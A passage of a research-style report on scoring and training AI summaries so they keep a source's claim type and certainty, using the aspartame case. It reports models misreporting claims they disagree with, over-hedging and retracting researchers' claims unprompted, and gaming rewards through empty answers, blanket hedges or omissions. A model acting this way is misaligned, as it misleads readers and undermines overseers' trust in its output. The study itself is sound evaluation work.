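"Diet drinks may give you cancer" keeps IARC's doubt in the word "may" but applies it to the reader's own chances of getting cancer. The error in the sentence about nine cans is subtler. That sentence makes the same type of claim as the source, about roughly the right exposure, but JECFA said only that intakes up to the limit are safe, not that harm begins above it. Such limits normally include a wide safety margin. The scorer therefore has to compare what the two claims assert as well as their type.

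The denying summary reports JECFA's limit correctly but wrongly presents weak evidence of a hazard as evidence that there is none. JECFA found the evidence of an association between aspartame and cancer in humans unconvincing, and IARC called for more research into whether aspartame is a hazard, but neither body concluded that it isn't one.

A scorer should report the direction of each error as well as the total score. If a summary earned one point for each claim whose type it kept, the inflating and denying summaries would both score 1 out of 2, even though the first would frighten readers and the second would falsely reassure them. For hundreds of summaries, a table with the claim types in the sources as rows and those in the summaries as columns would show which confusions are common.

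### How far people agree on the labels

A score depends on the quality of the labels behind it, and people often disagree about those labels. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) took about 800 pairs from SPICED, each with a finding from a paper and a finding from a news story or tweet, that people had rated as close matches. They paid annotators with relevant degrees to label the causal relationship, certainty, generality and sensationalism of each finding. The news story or tweet had a different causal label from the paper in 54% of the pairs and a different level of certainty in 60%.

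Only a minority of these changes exaggerated a finding into a causal claim. In 14.2% of the news pairs and 12.4% of the tweet pairs, the claim moved up to causation from a correlation or from an explicit statement that there was no relationship. The other changes included downgrades and findings that mentioned a relationship in only one version.

The annotators' average agreement on causality was also low, with a kappa of 0.21 (1 is perfect). If annotators often label the same sentence differently, some of the apparent changes between a paper and a news story must come from their disagreement. Wührl and colleagues reduced this noise by giving more weight to the more reliable annotators, but it is unclear how much remained. Researchers could measure it by including pairs of identical sentences, since any change recorded in those would be noise.

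The people who applied Yu's four causal codes reached 0.95, probably in large part because they followed rules about wording. Wording is a less reliable guide to hazard and risk. A "hazard index", for example, is about risk. Scorers could still follow a simple rule about meaning, counting a sentence as risk if it states or implies how likely harm is, and as hazard if it states only that harm can happen.

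Labeling one characteristic at a time also helps. When Wührl and colleagues asked people in a pilot study to label all four characteristics together, agreement was very low, so they split the work into separate tasks.

### Exaggeration detectors

Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, tried to automate part of the comparison. They assembled 663 pairs of conclusions from abstracts and press releases that experts had labelled for causal strength. The press release exaggerated the abstract's claim in 144 pairs, downplayed it in 113 and matched its strength in 406.

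One study compared two methods. In the first, a model read both sentences and predicted "exaggerates", "downplays" or "same". In the second, the model rated the strength of each sentence separately, and a program compared the ratings. With the same small set of training examples, the first method scored 47 and the second scored 57. With 4,500 labelled sentences, the second method reached 61.

These are macro F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines precision and recall for one label, and the macro score averages the three labels equally, so a program can't do well by always choosing the most common one. Always answering "same" would be right about 61% of the time but score about 25. The detectors had clearly learned something, but they made too many mistakes to be relied on to judge a single press release. Their task was also easier than a full scorer's, because the researchers had already picked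 out the sentences to compare.

Wright and Augenstein acknowledge that comparing strengths is an easier test, since the program can get both ratings wrong and still get the direction of the difference right. Even so, the result supports labelling the source and the summary separately before comparing them.

The detectors did worst on pairs that involved a direct causal claim. Even a better detector would miss many summaries that turn a hazard claim into a risk claim, because the four codes put "can cause" and "causes" in the same category.

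### A checklist for model judges

A model judge can follow more detailed instructions than these detectors. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a model write 30 questions for checking a summary, in five groups of six. The judge scores the summary from 1 to 10 on each question. A small program trained on human verdicts then uses the average score for each group to decide whether the summary is faithful.

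The checklist's questions about certainty cover dropped hedges, preliminary findings presented as established facts, and whether words such as "likely" and "possible" still match the source. Other questions cover invented causal links and omitted qualifying conditions. None of the 30 questions mentions hazard, exposure or dose. A judge might catch a missing dose under the question about qualifying conditions, but only if they think of a dose as a condition.

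The checklist is also less thorough than its length suggests. Two of its questions are identical, and at least five ask, in slightly different words, whether the summary states something uncertain as fact. Averaging can also hide a serious error. If the judge gives five of the six questions in a group a 10 and the other a 1, the group still averages 8.5.

For hazard and risk, researchers could add questions like these:

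- Does the summary state or imply how likely harm is when the source says only that harm is possible?
- Does the summary give the exposure that the source attached to the claim?
- Does the summary turn a low risk at one exposure into the absence of a hazard?
- Does the summary use a grade for the strength of the evidence as if it described the size of the danger?

Sheth and colleagues tested their method on news articles, not scientific papers. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the method's balanced accuracy averaged 74.9% across eight languages, from 64.7% in Amharic to 85.5% in Spanish. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful summaries that the judge passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it catches, so guessing would score 50%.

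Even a judge with the best of those figures could badly misestimate how common an error is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries turn a hazard into a risk, and a judge catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Its balanced accuracy is 85%, but it flags 40 bad summaries and 95 good ones, which gives an estimated error rate of 13.5% when the true rate is 5%. Researchers should have people check a sample of both the summaries the judge flags and those it passes, and use the results to correct the estimate.

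### What a validated judge can measure

The best-tested judge for a related error is the one Belem and colleagues used to measure certainty distortion. GPT-5.4 mini receives the original and the rewrite, labelled only "Text A" and "Text B". It describes the signs of certainty in both, then chooses from a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It does this twice, with the order reversed the second time, because model judges can favour whichever text comes first. If the two answers agree on direction but not on size, the milder one counts. If they disagree on direction, the pair counts as a tie.

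To validate the judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 people make the same comparison on a total of 240 pairs. The people's agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.25. Alpha compares how much the annotators disagreed with how much they would have disagreed by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.25, the annotators disagreed three-quarters as much as they would have if their ratings had been random.

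One person's rating is therefore a poor standard, but the average of many ratings is steadier because individual raters' quirks cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average, gives a rough idea of how many raters are needed. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.25, the average of nine has a reliability of about 0.75.

Belem and colleagues compared each annotator with the average of the others, using a correlation called Kendall's tau-b. To calculate it, take any two of the rewrites. The annotator and the average either agree on which one gained more certainty (a concordant comparison) or disagree (a discordant one). If C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant comparisons, then:

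τ_b = (C − D) ÷ √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

T₁ is the number of comparisons that only the annotator tied, and T₂ is the number tied only in the average. The result ranges from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).

Individual annotators had an average tau-b of 0.34 with the human consensus, compared with 0.47 for the model judge. Ignoring ties, a typical annotator put two rewrites in the same order as the consensus about two-thirds of the time, and the judge did so nearly three-quarters of the time. The annotators varied widely, so some probably beat the judge. The judge also scored about 0.16 higher than the certainty classifier from Wührl and colleagues.

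The judge is a reasonable substitute for one typical reader, but it is not an independent measure of the truth. If most readers miss that a hazard has become a risk, a judge that matches the consensus won't detect the change either. Belem and colleagues also validated it only for pairs that express the same underlying claim, and they warn that other uses need separate validation. A summary that turns a hazard into a risk makes a different claim, so their validation doesn't cover it.

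To validate a judge for claim type, researchers would need labels from people who know the difference between hazard and risk. They could start with pairs in which they had deliberately changed the claim type, so that they know the right answer. Belem and colleagues did something similar with 160 pairs of medical texts when they extended their judge to longer documents, and its verdicts generally followed the intended changes in certainty.

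### Faithful to the text or to the evidence

All of these methods need a standard of comparison, and a source text may be wrong. Wright and colleagues point out that two similar sentences may describe a finding equally poorly. A model that accurately summarises an exaggerated press release does what the user asked but still passes on the exaggeration.

Suppose a newspaper article claims that aspartame causes cancer in people who drink diet soda. The table shows how four possible summaries score against the article and against the conclusions of IARC and JECFA.

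| Summary | Faithful to the article? | Faithful to the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| "Aspartame gives people who drink diet soda cancer." | Yes | No |
| "There is limited evidence that aspartame can cause cancer." | No | Yes |
| "The article claims that aspartame gives people who drink diet soda cancer, but IARC found only limited evidence that it can." | Yes | Yes |
| "Aspartame has been proved harmless." | No | No |

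The second summary would leave a reader better informed about aspartame but misinformed about what the newspaper article said. The third avoids this by attributing each claim, although it needs information that the article may not contain.

A scorer should state whether a score measures fidelity to the paper's text or to the evidence, and preferably report both. The first shows what the model changed, and the second shows whether the reader ends up with an accurate claim, regardless of whether an error came from the paper or the model.

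*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) measures fidelity to the evidence. It uses Cochrane reviews as the trusted reference and calculates what share of the facts in a machine-written conclusion the review supports, and what share of the reviewers' conclusions the model covered. This method suits questions that a model answers from sources it finds itself, because there is no single source text to compare the answer with.

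Model judges can confuse whether a summary matches its source with whether it is true, and the error can go unnoticed. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* found that information a GPT model learned in training influences its ratings of whether a summary is consistent with its source. A judge trained on text about aspartame might mark down an accurate summary of the newspaper article because the article is wrong, or pass a summary that adds a correct fact missing from the article. Testing with invented substances such as veltrazine avoids this problem because the judge has learned nothing about them.

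The evidence on a hazard may not give scorers a single standard either. In IARC and JECFA's longer joint document, *Summary of findings of the evaluation of aspartame* (2023), IARC reports that all three usable studies found a positive association between artificially sweetened drinks and liver cancer, at least in important subgroups. JECFA looked at more types of cancer and concluded that the studies did not show a consistent association with any specific one. These statements are compatible, but a scorer who used only one as the reference might mark a correct report of the other as an error.

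Whether a summary is faithful also depends on which text the model received. The press release covers both assessments, but IARC's final monograph on aspartame reports only the hazard evaluation, because JECFA published its risk assessment separately. A summary of the press release that never mentions the acceptable daily intake therefore leaves out half of the announcement, but the same gap in a summary of the monograph isn't an omission.

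## What training and grading reward

Developers could use a score for changed claims to train models as well as to test them. Whether that would work depends partly on why models change claims.

A language model usually learns to predict text, then learns from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then goes through preference training. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, whose scores then guide the language model's training. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs directly.

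Belem and colleagues consider three explanations for the changes in certainty they measured: writing habits learned from text such as journalism, the model's prior beliefs about a claim, and preference training that favours decisive answers. They tested only the explanation about beliefs.

### Habits learned from journalism

Science journalists often cut hedges, while radiologists have standard phrases for degrees of doubt. The models distorted certainty more in news stories than in X-ray reports, as they would if they had learned both habits. When Belem and colleagues asked for news stories, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite tended to switch to openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the researchers' own "We find" and distorted fewer sentences.

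Journalism can't be the whole explanation, because the models also changed certainty when they were only paraphrasing. Not all human writers have the habit either, since the specialists whose summaries Peters and Chin-Yee examined did not generalise significantly more than the articles they summarised.

### Prior beliefs

Belem and colleagues found almost no correlation, about −0.1, between how much a model agreed with a claim and how it changed the claim's certainty.

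Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, found a much larger effect by using claims that models have reason to reject. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair were identical except that one made a claim the models agree with and the other made a conflicting claim. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The main measure was:

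faithfulness gap = % faithful when the model agrees − % faithful when it disagrees

When simply asked for a summary, every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, faithfully reporting only two-thirds of the claims it disagreed with. Its gap grew to 45.4 points when it was asked to reproduce the document's conclusion almost word for word.

The two studies are compatible. Belem's team used published findings, most of which a model has little reason to reject, while many of the claims Zahraei and colleagues used were misinformation. Zahraei and colleagues found almost no gap on subjects where the models had no firm view, including open scientific questions. Prior belief may therefore matter mainly when a source contradicts something the model has learned as settled. IARC's classification of aspartame could be such a case for a model that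 has learned that aspartame is safe, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Zahraei and colleagues also tested 328 real posts containing health misinformation and found the models' summaries unfaithful 37% to 46% of the time. Most of these failures were hedges, such as changing "confirmed" to "claims". That standard is too strict, since "the post claims that" is a good way to report a false post.

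The gap grew most during preference training. In the 70-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3, it rose from 4.2 points after supervised fine-tuning to 31.2 points after direct preference optimization (DPO). On safety-related topics, the share of summaries that silently reversed the document's claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Zahraei's team suggests that the training pairs taught the model to treat repeating a harmful claim as worse than misreporting it. When they trained their own model without safety data, its faithfulness on those topics improved by 7.5 points at the DPO stage.

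### A preference for answers without hedges

Earlier evidence against preference training comes from question answering. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model to score the first words of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings such as "It's" averaged 4.03. Openings that stressed certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain it's", averaged 0.82, and hedged ones, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", averaged −1.86.

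The researchers then looked at the human comparisons used to train the reward model, some of which were about summaries. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so the raters did not favor those either. They slightly preferred plain statements to hedged ones. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models without RLHF used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while models with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than hedges.

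A reward model can make summaries sound too certain just by preferring plain statements, because readers treat those as confident. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran with 25 people, players relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that stressed certainty. Changing "may cause" to "causes" would therefore raise a summary's score and make it sound certain to readers.

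These results are from 2023 models, and they don't fully apply to summaries. A question about a capital city has a definite answer, so a rater has good reason to prefer "It's Nouakchott" to a hedged answer. In a summary, the paper's hedge is part of the claim the model has to report.

Later research found that the bias persists. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) showed that reward models favour answers with a high confidence score attached. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one of the best available and the one from the capital-cities test. They began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the correct answer had this opening, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. More seriously, all five also preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to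 the same wrong answer with it.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. They compared a reward model's internal activations for hedged and direct answers, averaged the difference, and removed that component from the activations before the model calculated its score. Afterwards the reward models tended to favour hedged answers on questions they had got wrong and direct answers on questions they had got right. They did not train a language model with the corrected scores, so the effect on summaries is unknown.

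*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) reports the most relevant result on summaries. Three models trained with RLHF on people's overall preferences scored 11.8, 8.1 and 1.2 points lower (out of 100) on AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency, than versions without that training. However, AlignScore doesn't measure certainty or claim type, and one of the three models improved on another factuality measure.

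Preference training could plausibly inflate certainty in summaries, but no one has shown that it does. A direct test would be to have the same model rewrite a set of scientific sentences before and after preference training, then compare how much each version changes their certainty.

### Newer models that hedge too much

Some newer models hedge more than earlier ones, which suggests that training doesn't always reward confidence. In the news-writing test by Belem and colleagues, GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty of 31% of the sentences and raised it in 15%.

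Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, studied this tendency in 12 models, eight of them GPT versions. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked each model to revise them to hold up under peer review. They gave the models one paragraph at a time, without the rest of the paper. A model coder, without being told who had written each text, then counted the qualifications that had no support in the original paragraph and tracked whether each claim in the original had survived.

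The table shows some of the results. The first column of figures covers only paragraphs that analyse results, and the other two cover all types of paragraph.

| Writer | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original researchers | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
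| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.04 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 17% | 1.0% |

GPT-6 Astra again stood out for its caution when the models wrote paragraphs from a list of a paper's methods and results. The list included the unfavourable results, so missing information does not explain the extra caution. However, the newer GPT versions ran with high reasoning effort, which may explain part of the difference between them and the older ones.

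The number of qualifications the models added depended heavily on the request. None of the models added any when asked only to polish a paragraph. They added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns, and even Claude Opus 5.5 added some then. When asked to make the paragraph scientifically accurate, with no mention of review, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many as when asked to make it hold up under review. Someone who tells a model to "be accurate" may therefore get more qualifications as well as fewer errors.

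The models also reviewed their own paragraphs and revised them in response. After one round, the three GPT versions in this test had retracted 11% to 25% of the researchers' claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. After three rounds, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length.

Many of GPT-6 Astra's retractions were justified. Two PhD students compared 58 of the original claims with the full papers and agreed that the model had changed 48 of them. Both considered 28 of the changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. They agreed that 18 of the changes were outright retractions, and both judged 13 of these warranted and one unnecessary. None of the 18 involved a claim that both students considered supported, but one of the unnecessary changes affected a supported claim. The paper's readability scores had confirmed that one set of summaries was simpler, but the model wrote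 that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

GPT-6 Astra was fairly good at spotting overclaiming, but many of the qualifications that it and the other models added were unnecessary. The students examined 60 of these, from three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong.

A summariser that retracted claims in this way would be unfaithful to its source even when it was right about the evidence.

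### Reviewers who reward caveats

Model judges gave higher scores to rewrites with unsupported qualifications. Liao and colleagues took rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns and had another model delete only the unsupported qualifications. Two model judges then scored both versions from 1 to 10. The trimmed texts scored 0.82 points lower overall and 1.12 points lower for soundness. Part of the drop may be due to lost content, since the texts that lost the most words also lost the most points.

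Four PhD students read paragraphs by GPT-6 Astra, some rewritten to address a reviewer's concerns and others only polished. Each student saw only one version of any paragraph and did not know what the model had been asked to do. They rated the reviewer-oriented versions 0.7 points harder to read on a seven-point scale, and the authors seemed less certain to them by about one point out of five. Everyone answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so either the extra caveats did not stop the students from understanding the text or the questions were too easy to show it. The sample was very small, and the versions differed in more than their caveats.

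Liao and colleagues say they cannot tell which part of training produced the defensive style. Their warning against using AI review scores to train models without checking the added qualifications seems right. Training on scores from the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested would discourage hedges, and training on these AI reviewers' scores would encourage them, regardless of whether the source text contained the hedge.

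### Training pairs that differ only in the type of claim

A better reward would compare each summary with its source. No published study appears to have trained a model to preserve the type of claim, so the designs below are untested for that purpose. Some of their parts have worked on related problems.

One option is to build preference pairs in which two summaries differ only in claim type. For the invented pesticide veltrazine, the two summaries could be:

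- **Summary A:** "Veltrazine can cause kidney cancer in farm workers."
- **Summary B:** "Veltrazine will give about 4 in 1,000 farm workers kidney cancer after 20 years of spraying."

If the source text identifies only a hazard, A is the preferred summary and B the rejected one. If the source contains the risk estimate, the labels are reversed. DPO would then make the model more likely to write A for the hazard text and B for the risk text.

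Using both sources matters because a model trained only on the hazard text could learn to avoid numbers. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* that models easily learn such shortcuts. They trained models to answer a question when the accompanying text contained the answer and to reply "I don't know" when it didn't. In one version of the training data, all the answerable questions required several reasoning steps and all the unanswerable ones required only one.

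Llama 3.1 8B apparently learned to answer or decline based on the type of question. It declined to answer 62% of the single-step questions that it could have answered from the text, and answered 63% of the multi-step questions that it couldn't. When the training data included every question both with text that contained the answer and with text that didn't, these rates fell to 8% and 18%.

There is also evidence that the two summaries in a training pair should be similar. Ye and colleagues generated pairs of summaries, scored them with two automatic checkers, and kept only the pairs on which the checkers agreed. Training the small model BART on near-identical pairs raised its AlignScore on news summaries from 61.9 to 86.6, while training it on pairs with little wording in common raised the score only to 72.0. Larger models improved much less, partly because they started with higher scores.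 Two newer ones gained 0.7 to 2.6 points.

Despite these gains, when ChatGPT judged overall quality, it usually preferred summaries from models without the extra training. Ye and colleagues found that their models with the extra training had reduced the risk of errors by leaving out details. In a summary about a hazard, the missing detail could be the dose. Ordinary checkers would also miss many changes in claim type, so the labels should come from how the researchers constructed each pair.

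Better preference pairs can undo some of the harm done by earlier ones. Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt their DPO data so that the preferred responses were faithful summaries of claims the model disagreed with, then repeated DPO training. The faithfulness gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

### Rejecting summaries that change the claim

A checker can also work without further training of the summariser. The model writes several candidate summaries, and the checker compares the claims in each with those in the source and discards any summary that changes a claim. If it discards them all, the system can try again or quote the original sentence. Belem and colleagues suggest a similar method for preserving certainty but have not tested it.

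An imperfect checker could still help. Suppose 40% of candidate summaries change a claim, and the checker rejects 80% of these but also 10% of the good ones. Out of 100 candidates, it would pass 54 good summaries and 8 bad ones, reducing the error rate from 40% to about 13%.

The remaining errors would all be ones the checker misses. If it treats "poses a cancer risk" as equivalent to "can cause cancer", generating more candidate summaries will not remove that error. The problem gets worse if developers train the model on the summaries that pass, because the model will then learn to make the same kinds of errors.

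### Why penalising only exaggeration fails

In reinforcement learning, the model writes summaries, a scorer grades them, and training makes higher-scoring summaries more likely. Since most tested models exaggerate more often than they understate, a developer might penalise only exaggeration.

Suppose a model has to report 100 claims, 50 firm ("X causes Y") and 50 tentative ("X may cause Y"). It loses one point for each error the developer penalises. The table compares five strategies, using invented error counts.

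| Strategy | Exaggerated | Understated | Left out | Score: exaggeration penalised | Score: understatement also penalised | Score: omission also penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to match each claim | 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 | −10 | −15 |
| Hedge every claim | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | −50 | −50 |
| State every claim firmly | 50 | 0 | 0 | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Leave every claim out | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
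| Copy the source word for word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a grader penalises only exaggeration, a model that hedges everything gets a perfect score and beats one that tries to be accurate. If the grader also penalises understatement, hedging loses that advantage, but a model can still get a perfect score by reporting nothing. If the grader penalises omission too, trying to match the strength of each claim beats every strategy except copying the source.

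If a developer penalised a model only for turning hazard claims into risk claims, the model could avoid the penalty by writing "can cause cancer" every time, even when the source gave a measured risk.

The penalties don't have to be equal. Let *a* be the penalty for exaggerating, *b* the penalty for understating, and *p* the model's estimate of the probability that the source supports the firm wording. Firm wording then costs (1 − *p*) × *a* on average, and hedging costs *p* × *b*. The model does better with the firm wording when:

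*p* > *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

If grading penalizes exaggeration and understatement equally, the model should use the firm wording when it is more than 50% sure that wording is correct. If grading penalizes exaggeration three times as heavily, the threshold rises to 75%, which may suit medical summaries. If grading doesn't penalize understatement, the threshold is 100%, so the model should hedge whenever it has any doubt.

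The penalty for omission must also be at least *ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the penalties for the other two errors. Otherwise, the model will do better by leaving out the claims it is least sure how to word. If *a* and *b* are each one point, the minimum is half a point. Summaries have to leave something out, so this penalty should apply only to the main claims and to details they depend on, such as the dose.

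Researchers already use similar rewards in question answering. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common scheme in which a correct answer earns points, declining to answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer receives a fixed penalty. Each penalty size sets a single balance between caution and coverage, so developers have to decide in advance how cautious the model should be.

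Zhang and colleagues took a point from their models both for answering without enough information and for declining when the information was there. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of multi-step questions on which it made both decisions correctly rose from 37.7% to 71.5%. The models answered too often when the training data had more answerable questions, and declined too often when it had more unanswerable ones. A summariser would probably need a similar balance of firm and tentative claims in its training data.

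### What a model could still exploit

Copying the source gets a perfect score in every column of the table, and for a short source it may be acceptable. But a copy is useless to someone who can't understand the original or has no time to read it. A length limit would stop the model from copying the whole text, but the model could still string together technical sentences.

Penalising copied wording would also cause a problem, because models often drop hedges when they rephrase a sentence. It may be better to let the model copy the few words that indicate the type of claim and the dose, and to reward it separately for making the rest easy to read, but this is also untested.

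*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model only for stating its confidence accurately. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Those answers were wrong, so its stated confidence was accurate and it got a perfect score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that other models exploited rewards of this kind by declining to answer, and did so less often when they could gain nothing from a wrong answer.

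A summariser might write "The report discusses veltrazine and kidney cancer", which contains no claim for a checker to mark as changed. The scorer should count that as an omission. The summariser might also end every summary with "This describes a hazard, not a risk", even when the source gives a risk. To discourage that, the scorer would have to penalise added claims as well as changed and missing ones.

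Developers could run the reader test proposed for veltrazine on a sample of high-scoring summaries to look for tricks they had not anticipated. If a summary of a hazard passes the checker but its readers are far more likely than the source's readers to estimate a number of cancers, the model has probably learned to satisfy the checker without preserving the claim.
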